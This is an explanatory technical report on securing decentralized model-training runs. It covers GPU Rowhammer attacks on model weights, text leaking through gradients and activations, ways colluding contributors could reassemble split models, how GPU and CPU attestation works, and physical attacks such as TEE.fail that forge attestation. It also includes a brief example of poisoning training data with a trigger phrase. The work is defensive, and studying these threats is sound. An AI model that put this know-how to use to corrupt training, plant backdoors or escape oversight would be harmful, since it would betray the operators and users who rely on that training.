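Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, first demonstrated Rowhammer on a discrete graphics card. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and found eight bits they could flip across the four memory banks they tested. They then attacked five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Flipping the top exponent bit of one weight cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80% to as little as 0.02%. Flipping less significant bits had almost no effect.

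The attack was on inference and worked only if the attacker's program shared the GPU with the victim's, error-correcting memory (ECC) was off, and the victim's software used a memory manager that quickly reuses freed memory. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or an A100.

These conditions are plausible on a shared server but unusual on a home PC. A contributor who wants to sabotage a run doesn't need Rowhammer, because they can edit the weights directly. An attack would more likely come from another customer on a rented GPU, or from malware on an honest contributor's computer. In either case the contributor may not know about it, and it would look to the operator like an accidental memory fault.

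ECC can correct the single-bit flips reported in *GPUHammer*. Turning it on used about 6.5% of the card's memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. For a year, ECC seemed to be a fairly complete defense and worth this overhead.

### Newer attacks and consumer cards

Several attacks from 2026 went beyond corrupting a model and took over the whole computer. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) tested 25 workstation cards and flipped bits on 16 of the 17 RTX A6000s, but on none of the eight newer RTX 6000 Adas. On an A6000, the attack used these flips to alter the tables that record where the GPU's data is stored. An ordinary GPU program could then read and change all of the computer's main memory.

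Wan, Guo and colleagues achieved a similar takeover in *GeForge* and found more than 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a popular gaming card. Their takeover worked only when no IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach, was active. Many computers have one that is turned off. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes a takeover that works even with the IOMMU on.

ECC stopped these attacks, but not the one in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). *GPUThor* found between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four models of workstation card with ECC off. With that many flips, some fall in the same group of bits, and ECC can miss three wrong bits in a group or "correct" them to another wrong value.

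With ECC on, an A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each error made the card unusable until someone reset it. The researchers also gained full control of the host computer after about four days of preparation. One method used a rare triple flip that ECC missed, and it worked with the IOMMU on. Another used double flips, which ECC detects, but the card took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, long enough for the attack to succeed. This method needed the IOMMU to be off.

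The results are more reassuring for the gaming cards that contributors to Pluralis-8B used most. *GPUThor* produced no bit flips on an RTX 4090, which uses GDDR6X memory, though the test covered only one gigabyte of it. The RTX 5090 uses GDDR7, which has error correction inside the chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, researchers had not managed to compromise cards with either memory type.

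These negative results may not last. *GPUHammer* found about 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000. A year later, *GPUThor* used a better attack and found more than 114,000 on the same model. Workstation cards are also a concern, since some Pluralis-8B contributors had them.

None of these attacks targeted a training run. On a card with ECC, a sudden rise in corrected errors is a useful warning sign. But Lin and colleagues found that the error counter mostly stops after a few thousand errors, and it does not record flips that ECC misses.

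### What gradients and activations reveal

A participant can sometimes recover private text from the messages that a run sends them, without attacking any hardware. Suppose that one layer multiplies an input *x* by its weights *W* to get *y* = *Wx*. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to *y*, the gradient of the weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta x^{\mathsf T}$$

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of *x*. Anyone who receives the gradient for a single token can therefore read off the layer's input, apart from its overall scale. With *N* tokens, the gradient is a sum:

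$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i x_i^{\mathsf T}$$

The inputs are now mixed together, and separating them becomes harder as *N* grows.

The first layer of a language model leaks especially easily. It is a table with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and unless the model reuses the table for its output, only the rows for tokens in the text receive a gradient. The gradient from a short message would therefore reveal which words the message contained, though not their order.

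Reconstructing a particular passage from a Covenant-72B upload would be very difficult, because each upload combines nearly 12 million tokens over 30 steps and leaves out most of the values. The text was also mostly public. The danger is greater when contributors train on their own private data, such as medical notes, and send frequent updates from small batches. Having a trusted machine combine the updates before anyone else sees them would help, but that machine could still read them.

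Activations leak the text more directly because they carry separate information about every position in it. Even after compression, the activations in Pluralis-8B took about 1,600 bits per token, far more than the 17 bits needed to identify one token in a vocabulary of 100,000. The compression was designed to save bandwidth, and there is no reason to expect it to hide the text.

A contributor in a middle stage would need the weights of the earlier stages to decode the activations, or enough known text paired with its activations to train a decoder. Such decoding hardly matters for Pluralis-8B, which was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages. An operator with confidential text should assume that contributors who receive activations may be able to read the text.

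### Splitting the model so that nobody can copy it

If a model is split by layers, one owner can copy only a single stage at a time. However, the owner could leave, rejoin under another name and receive a different stage, repeating this until they had copied every stage open to contributors.

Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose a way to make stages collected at different times incompatible. Let *V* be the last weight matrix in one stage and *U* the first in the next. At regular intervals, the machines choose a random invertible matrix *T* and replace the weights as follows:

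$$V \rightarrow VT, \qquad U \rightarrow T^{-1}U$$

The model still gives the same answers, because *T* and its inverse cancel:

$$(VT)(T^{-1}U)=VU$$

An example with single numbers shows why old and new pieces do not fit together. Suppose *V* = 2 and *U* = 3, so their product is 6. After a first change with *T* = 5, the weights are 10 and 0.6. After a second with *T* = 4, they are 40 and 0.15. Both pairs still multiply to 6, but someone who combines the 10 from the first pair with the 0.15 from the second gets 1.5, and needs the missing factor of 4 to repair the model. In Llama 3.2 1B, that factor is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, which is far too large to guess.

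In simulations on one machine, 10,000 such changes left the quality of two small language models practically unchanged. Training three sizes of GPT-2 with the method gave almost the same loss as ordinary training and took 1.6% longer. The training result depends on matrices that rotate the activations without stretching them and on a compatible optimizer. Long and colleagues used Muon. AdamW, the more common choice, scales each weight's update separately, so rotating the weights would change how the model trains.

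An attacker could still try to repair a mismatched model by training it further. In tests on Llama 3.2 1B, this took at least 60% of the compute needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch. But the test model had a mismatch between every pair of layers. A Pluralis-8B stage has four blocks, so an attacker would have fewer mismatches to repair, and the percentage could be lower.

### What colluding contributors could do

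The method does not protect against anyone who holds all the stages at once. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that an attacker has far too little computing power to cover the whole model. But an attacker needs only one copy of each stage, which need not be a large share of all the machines.

If the operator assigns machines at random to five stages, five colluding machines have a 3.8% chance of covering every stage, and ten have a 52% chance. Ten machines are 3% of the 330 contributor machines that took part in Pluralis-8B. Agora's actual procedure might make covering every stage easier. According to Avraham and colleagues, it sends new machines to stages that are short of them, which would tend to spread a group of newcomers across stages. The operator could restrict each participant to one stage, but this would not stop separate people from cooperating, or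 one person from using several names.

The method also relies on each machine deleting *T* after use, but a dishonest owner can keep a record. The machines on both sides of a boundary know its *T*, and all replicas of a stage have to use the same one, or averaging would mix incompatible weights. In a seven-stage model like Pluralis-8B, two colluding machines that stayed in stages three and five would therefore learn every *T* used between the middle five stages, and could use them to align copies of stages two, four and six that an accomplice had collected earlier. The copies would be somewhat out of date because training had continued, but late in a run the weights usually change slowly.

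Another weakness is that if the same text passes through the model at two different times, comparing the activations could reveal the missing matrix. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent, which seems reasonable for a training run that uses each text only once. It may be harder to prevent when the finished model answers questions from the public, since anyone can ask the same question twice.

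A contributor can always copy the stage currently on their machine, so Avraham and colleagues go too far when they write that with this method, nobody can ever extract the weights from it. The method gives a useful but much narrower protection by making it harder for one person with a few machines to assemble a complete model over time. Pluralis kept the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B for itself, and its services saved checkpoints of the run, so the company could presumably assemble the full model.

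Long and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the weights scattered also prevents outsiders from inspecting them or shutting the model down, and could help people who want to run a harmful service. They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behavior.

### What contributors risk at home

Contributors have to trust the operator too. The training program normally runs with the same permissions as the contributor's other software, so a malicious or hacked version could read documents and saved passwords, or look for other devices on the home network. Checking the program once is not enough if it updates itself.

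Code can also come from the model or from other participants. In INTELLECT-2, contributors' machines ran programs that the model had written. In Covenant-72B, machines downloaded files from as many as 20 other participants. Some common file formats for model weights can contain code that runs when a program opens the file, so an operator should use a format that holds only numbers.

A contributor can limit the damage a training program can do by running it in a restricted account or a virtual machine. A program that already has access to the contributor's files can read them without flipping bits, but Rowhammer could let a restricted program escape. *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* showed that a GPU program without special privileges can take over the whole computer. An attack could also make the card less useful. In the *GPUThor* tests, 18 hours of attack made an A6000 permanently report a memory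 failure, which Nvidia treats as grounds for returning the card.

OSG (2026), a network through which institutions share computing capacity, passed on Nvidia's advice to owners who lend their GPUs. The advice is to turn on ECC where the card supports it, turn on the IOMMU and check that it is working, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. Updating the driver does not fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

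Training software reveals some information about its user even when it isn't malicious. Agora records each machine's GPU and network use, which can suggest when the owner is at the computer, and a direct connection between two machines reveals each one's internet address to the other. The safest choice is a separate computer with no personal files and no access to the rest of the home network, but that isn't easy for someone lending their only gaming PC overnight.

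## Trusted execution environments and remote attestation on GPUs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) should stop even a machine's owner from reading the weights or changing the training program while it runs. Remote attestation lets a distant operator check that the environment is genuine before sending it work.

### Why a program cannot vouch for itself

An operator cannot verify a contributor's training program by asking it to send a hash of its own file, because an owner who has altered the program can make it send the hash of the original. Requiring the program to hash a random number from the operator together with its code does not help, because the owner can keep an unaltered copy of the code on disk and hash that instead.

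Reports about the hardware have the same weakness, so the owner can make an RTX 4090 look like an H100.

In hardware attestation, a small, separate processor on the chip signs a record of the software that started. The signing key is stored inside the chip, where neither the owner nor the training program can read it.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Nvidia publishes few details of how its GPUs do this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the process on an H100 by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the GPU, and by reading its patents. It works roughly as follows:

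1. At manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts, permanent code in the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware, the chip's built-in software. Later pieces also have to pass a signature check before they run. The GPU records a hash, or measurement, of what it loads.
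3. The GPU combines its secret with firmware measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for it.
4. The verifier, a program that acts for the operator, sends a nonce, which is a random number it has never used before. The GPU returns a report that includes the nonce and the measurements, signed with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key to Nvidia's root certificate, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a tampered driver could supply a false one.
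6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for that firmware and driver, and compares them with the measurements in the report. A single mismatch makes the attestation fail.

The third step can be written as

$$k_{\text{attest}} = \mathrm{KDF}(\text{secret},\ \text{firmware measurements})$$

where KDF is a key derivation function, which mixes its inputs into a new key. Changing the measured firmware therefore changes the key.

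The signature check at startup blocks firmware that Nvidia never approved. But an old version with a known security hole also has a valid signature, so the operator needs the measurements to see which version is running. The nonce stops an owner from reusing a good report after changing the machine.

In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready. Users can do this by hand, according to Nvidia's release notes (2025), so the operator has to see the signed report because a running GPU is not evidence that anyone has checked it.

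### Joining the GPU to a protected virtual machine

The GPU's report covers its firmware and driver, but not the training program, which starts on the CPU. Nvidia's confidential computing therefore also needs a TEE on the CPU, called a confidential virtual machine. This virtual machine runs a separate operating system, and the CPU encrypts its memory with a key that the host's software never has. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

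The CPU signs its own report on the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. An operator who built that software and knows its correct measurement can use the report to check that the machine started with the right training program. The operator needs both this report and the GPU's. Intel offers a service that checks the CPU's report, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and returns a combined result. If Nvidia's service is down, the operator gets no result.

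The operator also has to know that an upload came from the machine that passed the check. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (Lee, António and Khan, 2024) describes a way to do this in a network of machines owned by strangers. Each protected environment creates a key pair when it starts and ties the public key to its attestation report. The private key stays inside the environment, so a message signed with it should have come from there.

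Data travels between the CPU and the GPU over connections that the owner could tap, so the driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU first agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. To send data to the GPU, the driver encrypts it and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can see. The GPU copies the data, decrypts it and puts it in a protected part of its own memory. Results return the same way.

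The encryption method, AES-GCM, adds a tag to each message, and the tag no longer matches if anyone changes the message. Both sides also count the messages, so an old one sent again fails the check.

The H100's memory sits in the same package as the processor and stores data unencrypted, but a firewall in the GPU blocks the host from reading it. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has separate memory chips, so it also encrypts the traffic between the GPU and its memory.

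Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million control addresses on an H100. In confidential mode, only 1,042 returned anything other than zero or an error. They also found that the contents of commands to the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but some of the accompanying metadata was not. A hostile host might change this metadata to reorder, repeat or omit commands, which could affect the integrity of a computation. The researchers did not use this weakness to produce a wrong result, and they reported their findings to Nvidia.

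Nvidia offers a "bare-metal" mode for AI companies that run their own software on someone else's hardware. This mode requires trusting whoever administers the host software. In an open training run, that would usually be the contributor, so the operator should insist on a confidential virtual machine or a protected container instead.

### Which machines qualify

Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition. It omits the B300, which Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (July 2026) includes. Nvidia has since added its Rubin generation.

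| GPU | One protected GPU | Several protected GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Yes | Eight, with unencrypted traffic between them |
| B200, B300 | Yes | Up to eight, with encrypted traffic |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Yes | No |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Sold as a full rack | 72, with encrypted traffic |

The first three rows also require a server CPU. Nvidia lists AMD's Milan and Genoa EPYCs and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids Xeons. One validated machine in Nvidia's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* has two EPYC processors, eight RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition cards and about 1.5 terabytes of memory.

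The list of GPUs that support confidential computing includes no GeForce gaming cards, nor the Workstation Edition of the RTX PRO 6000. The RTX 5090 uses the same chip design as the RTX PRO 6000, so Nvidia may have left it out partly as a product decision rather than because of a hardware limit. Even if Nvidia enabled the feature on gaming cards, a typical home PC would lack a suitable CPU. The DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer, does not support confidential computing either, according to a reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum.

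AMD's SEV-SNP protects virtual machines on server CPUs and treats attached devices as untrusted, so it does not by itself protect an AMD graphics card. AMD does not appear to offer a GPU TEE on its Radeon gaming cards. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs attested software, but on servers that Apple controls. Macs have a separate security processor that protects cryptographic keys, but Apple does not appear to offer a protected environment for running a stranger's GPU work on a home Mac.

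Researchers have tried to check ordinary GPUs without special GPU hardware. Gu and colleagues cite SAGE, which did this from the CPU using SGX, an older Intel TEE. Intel has removed SGX from its newer desktop processors, so this approach would not help most owners of recent gaming PCs.

An attestation requirement would apparently have excluded every machine in the Pluralis-8B fleet. Of the contributor machines, 55% had an RTX 4090 or 5090. Another 22% had an L40S, which belongs to a generation without confidential computing, and the rest had workstation cards.

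Covenant-72B, by contrast, called for at least eight B200s per participant, and those cards are on the list. A participant who rented them would still have needed the hosting company to enable the feature, which requires changing the server's firmware settings and host software.

### How much slower training becomes

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides the most useful training measurements. It compares runs with and without CPU and GPU protection on one server with eight B200s, using the same hardware and disks. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in showing low overhead.

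An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), emulated the encryption between GPUs and reported much higher figures.

| Training run | GPUs | Time relative to unprotected training | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, BF16 | 8 | 1.13× | Measured |
| Same model, FP8 | 8 | 1.24× | Measured |
| 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 1.11× | Measured |
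| Average of six smaller models | 4 | 8.68× | Emulated |
| GPT-2 XL, default settings | 4 | 41.6× | Emulated |
| GPT-2 XL, larger transfers | 4 | 3.03× | Emulated |

Asad and Grunseid found that the calculations ran at full speed. The slowdown came from encrypting the traffic in which the GPUs combine their results. With FP8, the calculations take less time but this traffic does not shrink, so encryption accounts for a larger share of each step's time.

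In Lee and colleagues' setup, each GPU held the whole model, and the GPUs averaged their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With *n* GPUs, each averaging operation has 2(*n* − 1) stages, and at every stage a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. Each of these also needs an authentication calculation. If a training step has *k* averaging operations, the total per GPU is

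$$4k(n-1)$$

GPT-2 XL had 142 averaging operations per step, which required 1,704 encryption and authentication operations on four GPUs. Sending the data in fewer, larger pieces reduced the slowdown from 41.6x to about 3x.

These figures probably overstate the slowdown on current hardware. Nvidia had not yet released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so the researchers emulated it with their own encryption programs, which ran on the GPUs. For language models, the emulated times differed from those on a real H100 by only 1.3% on average. But this check used a single H100, so it did not cover the traffic between GPUs, which caused most of the slowdown. GPT-2 XL also processed only one text per GPU at a time, so there was little computation relative to the encryption.

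If a Covenant-72B participant's eight B200s slowed down by 13%, a 20-minute round of computing would take about 23 minutes, though the actual time would depend on how the participant divided the model among the GPUs. Confidential mode also blocks a fast method of moving data directly between GPUs and the network. This would slow down a large data center but would hardly affect open runs, because their contributors exchange data over much slower internet connections.

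A contributor with one GPU avoids the traffic between GPUs and should lose much less time. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU at about 10 gigabytes per second. In a run like Pluralis-8B, a machine holds roughly a billion weights and keeps the master copy in main memory. Moving a billion gradients out of the GPU and a billion weights back, at four bytes each, would take about 0.8 seconds. Pluralis-8B made one update every 58 seconds on average, so the transfers would take less than 2% of that time. This is an estimate from measured transfer speeds and has not been ​checked against a training run.

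Confidential mode can slow a GPU much more when the software is poorly adapted to it. When Asad and Grunseid generated text on one GPU, confidential mode reduced speed by 35% to 39% with standard software, and by less than 1% after they changed how the software sent work to the GPU. These figures matter for runs like INTELLECT-2, in which contributors generate text. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal speed for such work. In its own tests on B300s, speed fell by 1% to 7.5%, and only two of the 14 configurations lost 2% or less.

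### What a valid attestation proves

The result of a GPU check is a list of statements called claims. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, they include the driver and firmware versions, whether the nonce matches, and whether the measurements match the reference values. Together with the CPU's report and a key tied to it, these claims answer some of an operator's questions but not others:

| Question | Answer from valid reports |
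|---|---|
| Is the GPU genuine, with firmware that Nvidia has published? | Yes |
| Did the virtual machine start with the operator's program? | Yes |
| Did the upload come from that virtual machine? | Yes, if its key signed the upload |
| Has the program stayed unaltered since launch? | Probably, unless an attacker found a flaw in it |
| Did the GPU calculate correctly? | No answer |
| Was the training text sound? | No answer, unless the program checks it |
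| Who owns the machine? | No answer |

Even the first three answers hold only if nobody has extracted the signing keys. TEE.fail and related attacks have extracted such keys from server CPUs. The answers also depend on Nvidia and the CPU's maker having issued certificates only to genuine chips and written sound firmware, most of which outsiders cannot inspect.

Each GPU has its own identity key, so one card cannot be used for ten registrations if each requires a different attested GPU. This makes fake participants more expensive, although someone with ten GPUs can still register ten times.

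*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) excludes denial of service from the guarantee, because the owner can always unplug the machine. It also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which is a much more serious gap when the owner may be the attacker.

### A genuine GPU that calculates wrongly

Suppose an honest contributor has a genuine B200 with a defect in one of its multipliers. The card starts normally, because the separate processor that checks the firmware does not use the faulty multiplier. The measurements match Nvidia's reference values, the nonce is correct and every certificate is valid. The CPU's report also shows that the virtual machine loaded the right training program, so the operator accepts the machine.

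During training, the GPU has to calculate one entry of a gradient:

$$0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.125 + 0.375 = 0.5$$

In binary, 0.375 is 0.011. The defect forces the second digit after the point to 0, so the multiplier returns 0.001, which is 0.125. The GPU adds the two products and gets 0.25, half the correct value.

None of the later security steps can detect this. The GPU encrypts 0.25 and adds a valid tag, which shows that nobody changed the number on its way to the CPU. The training program includes the number in its upload, and the virtual machine signs it. The operator then receives a wrong gradient, even though the tag and the signature are both valid.

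A GPU's attestation report identifies the chip and the software that controls it. Nvidia describes attestation as independent confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended", but "operating as intended" is too strong if it includes correct arithmetic, because a defective multiplier doesn't change the chip's identity or its software.

Attestation can still help the operator find the fault. Self-tests can be part of the program the CPU measures, so the operator has good reason to believe they ran, even if the owner is dishonest. However, the tests would miss small errors and some permanent defects.

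The operator therefore still needs to recompute a sample of the work on other machines. If an attested machine returns a wrong result, a faulty card is more likely to be the cause than an altered program, so the operator has reason to suspend the machine for testing rather than take the contributor's whole deposit. However, an owner could cause similar errors on purpose by overheating the card or disturbing its power supply.

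Confidential mode may make the suspect card harder to test, because it turns off detailed profiling and some timing functions, which could leak information about protected data. An engineer may have to switch the mode off to investigate. Doing so changes the load on the card and could hide an intermittent fault, as heavy monitoring partly did at ByteDance.

### Honest code with poisoned data

An attested program can also calculate a correct gradient from harmful text. Suppose the operator assigns a contributor a file of web pages, and the program downloads it through a connection the contributor controls. The contributor substitutes a file in which a rare phrase is always followed by a particular false statement. The program trains on this file as designed, and both attestation reports stay valid because they cover the software that started, not the text it read later. Recomputing the step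 from the same altered file would give the same gradient.

The operator can prevent this substitution by putting the correct hash of every assigned file into the measured program, or by having the program accept only hash lists that the operator has signed. The program then rejects any file that does not match. Attestation is very useful here because the owner cannot remove the check without changing the program's measurement.

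A matching hash shows only that the contributor used the agreed file. If someone planted the harmful text on a public website before the operator collected it, every honest machine will train on it. The method also fails when contributors bring private data, such as medical notes, because the operator has no reference hash to compare theirs against. The program could filter the data or limit how much one contributor can change the model, but it cannot verify that a plausible medical note is true.

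The owner can also feed the program old data by shutting it down and restoring an earlier copy of its saved files. These files may be genuine and correctly encrypted, so they would pass a check of their contents alone. *SENTRA* (Zarezadeh, Eisoldt and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping training data and weights in a store that tracks versions and protects against such rollbacks. In a run like Covenant-72B, the operator could get much of the same protection by giving each round a new number and signing the hash of the weights that round must start from.

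## Attestation when the attacker owns the machine

Attestation works only if a machine's owner cannot access its signing keys. In a cloud data center, guards, locks and cameras keep strangers away from the hardware, so an attacker usually has to work through software. A contributor to an open training run has physical access to the machine and can keep trying for months.

*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to audit private software inside TEEs. It recommends that nobody with a reason to cheat have physical access to the server, and suggests a neutral cloud company as the host. Contributors to an open run can't follow this advice if they use their own machines.

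### What TEE.fail showed

*Poster: TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an attack that they disclosed in October 2025. They placed a device between a server's memory and its motherboard and recorded the encrypted traffic. The equipment cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, whereas earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000.

The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated "UpToDate", so missing updates were not to blame. They could then sign reports for protected virtual machines that did not exist. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, the attack took about 15 minutes. The survey also describes a forged report that passed Intel's signature check despite containing nonsensical measurements.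 An operator who compares measurements with the expected values would reject that report, but an attacker with the key can also sign a report containing the expected values.

The researchers presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran two applications, one of them an interface for a language model, without a TEE. They did not have to break the GPU's protection. Nvidia's check passed because the GPU report was genuine, and they could forge the CPU report that is supposed to show which virtual machine the GPU belongs to. In an open run, a contributor could do the same and train with an altered program on an unprotected card.

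Chuang and colleagues report a narrower result for AMD. They extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, but they do not report forging AMD's attestation. Sakurai explains in *TEE Anchor* (2026) that forgery is possible on Intel machines because they hold the attestation key in main memory. An AMD owner could still cheat if a protected training program signs its uploads with a key it created at startup. The owner could extract that key and sign false uploads while the real machine keeps producing valid attestation reports.

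Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, were made public a few weeks earlier and worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap also extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX with equipment costing under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Battering RAM, which KU Leuven developed with the University of Birmingham, used a device costing less than 50 euros to redirect memory accesses and reach protected data.

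### Encryption that repeats itself

Server processors encrypt main memory with a deterministic method, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value until the key changes:

$$c = E_k(a, m)$$

Here *m* is the data, *a* the address, *k* the encryption key and *c* the value in memory. Someone who sees the same *c* twice at one address knows that it held the same data both times, even without decrypting it. If an address only ever holds "yes" or "no", an observer will see two encrypted values there, and learning the meaning of one reveals the other.

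Cryptographic keys are too long and random to guess whole. But programs often process a key in small pieces with few possible values, and repetitions among those pieces can reveal the key.

Intel's earlier SGX for desktop processors also mixed in a value *n* that changed with every write:

$$c = E_k(a, n, m)$$

The same data then looked different each time it was encrypted. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this property to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in existing processors.

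### What the chipmakers say

Intel and AMD both say their TEEs were never meant to stop this kind of physical attack. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) treats such attacks as out of scope and lists the processors to which the research applies: fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6. In a note on the two earlier attacks, Intel (2025) says it published this limit in 2021 and does not plan to list those attacks in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because AMD's TEEs were not designed to stop such attacks. Nvidia also treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

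Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* notes that all three chipmakers promote TEEs for servers in remote locations, where physical tampering is a leading concern. In its TDX white paper, Intel claimed some defense against attackers who capture or redirect memory contents, but none against those who restore old contents.

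The complaint about marketing is fair, but the technical limit is reasonable for a cloud customer whose provider guards the building. It is much more serious for an open training run, where ordinary participants own the machines and have physical access to them.

Since the attacks, Intel has not changed the encryption, but it has started to address who has possession of the machine. Its 2025 note advises customers to find out how well a platform is physically protected, and in 2026 it published a format owners can use to vouch for their machines.

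### One stolen key, many false machines

Intel certifies a key for each server processor. That key signs further attestation keys, which sign the reports. Someone who extracts the certified key can create as many attestation keys as they like, on any computer, and every report signed with them will trace back to Intel's root certificate. In a run like Covenant-72B, which averaged together at most 20 uploads per round, an attacker with one stolen key could in principle supply all 20.

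The operator can prevent one stolen key from being used for many false machines. Intel's certificate ties the key to an identifier for one processor, so all the false machines would share that identifier. Accepting each processor only once would limit a stolen key to one false machine, but it would also turn away honest contributors who run several virtual machines on one server. Checking for repeated GPUs helps in a similar way, but a GPU can answer attestation requests without doing any of the training.

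If someone discovers the last false machine, the chipmaker can revoke its certificate by adding it to a public list, and verifiers then reject every attestation report that depends on it. But the owner can record memory traffic without changing anything the reports measure, so a cheat who behaves plausibly may never attract attention. Sakurai notes that a chipmaker may also take time to act when someone reports a stolen key.

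In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod points out that someone could extract a key from a processor, sell the processor, and use the key months or years later. Revoking the key would then also block the buyer's machine until it got a new identity, even if the buyer was honest.

A factory reset gives an Intel platform a new identity, which helps such a buyer. An operator who accepts only the new identity will reject reports signed under the old one, but an operator who checks only Intel's certificates may keep accepting the old key until Intel revokes it.

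Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes how Intel brings machines back to a trusted state after a security update, and Sakurai notes that attestation keys change with each update. This process works well against a software flaw that the update fixes, but it does little against an owner who can repeat a physical attack and extract the new key.

Revocation also doesn't undo uploads that are already part of the model. To choose which saved version to restore, the operator would need a record of which machine sent each upload.

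### Proving where a machine is

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that attestation shows what code is running but not where. Its design, Data Center Execution Assurance, links the attestation report to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component, in a known data center. *Mind the Gap*, a forum post on the same design, says the operator then relies on both the chipmaker and the data center.

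The link between the attestation report and the certificate has to be specific to one machine. Otherwise an attacker could present a genuine report from a server at home with a genuine certificate copied from an honest data center.

Intel's format makes this link through a platform identifier. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that the platform with a given identifier belongs to a named owner. The verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. Intel has released open-source tools for making and checking these statements.

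Individual statements cannot be withdrawn, and Intel's tool makes them valid for five years by default. If a hosting company sold a server after one year, its statement could lead others to wrongly trust the new owner for another four. Bronk and colleagues therefore recommend shorter validity periods and a factory reset when a machine changes owners.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor works much the same way but adds a revocation list that the hosting company controls. The design covers AMD and Arm as well as Intel, although Sakurai could test the Arm version only in emulation. Checking a certificate added about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The TPM-based design takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to get its extra evidence, which is still negligible for a machine that joins a training run for days.

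For now, whether a report identifies the host depends on the company. The Ritual engineer's survey compares them as follows:

| Host | Does the attestation show who hosts the machine? |
|---|---|
| Amazon's Nitro | Yes, but Nitro does not encrypt memory as TDX and SEV-SNP do |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, through a certificate from Microsoft |
| Google Cloud confidential virtual machines | No, though Google was reportedly working on it |
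| Physical servers from OVH or OpenMetal | No |

Location checks also move trust to the hosting company and its staff. An employee with access to the servers could still attack them, and a government could order the company to help. For most training runs, these risks are far smaller than the risk of giving every contributor private access to the hardware.

These checks are not useful for a home machine, because confirming its location does not keep the owner away from its memory. The owner could still sign an ownership statement, and an inspector could confirm the address. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which keeps a register of checked machines, already uses human witnesses for its basic level.

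The run could still be open to strangers, but they would have to pay to rent servers from approved companies and could not lend the gaming PCs they already own. In the survey, every TEE network that published a response to the attacks either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them. Secret Network, for example, automatically admits machines hosted on Azure, while other machines need to be on an approved list or win a vote.

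### Checking the work of attested machines

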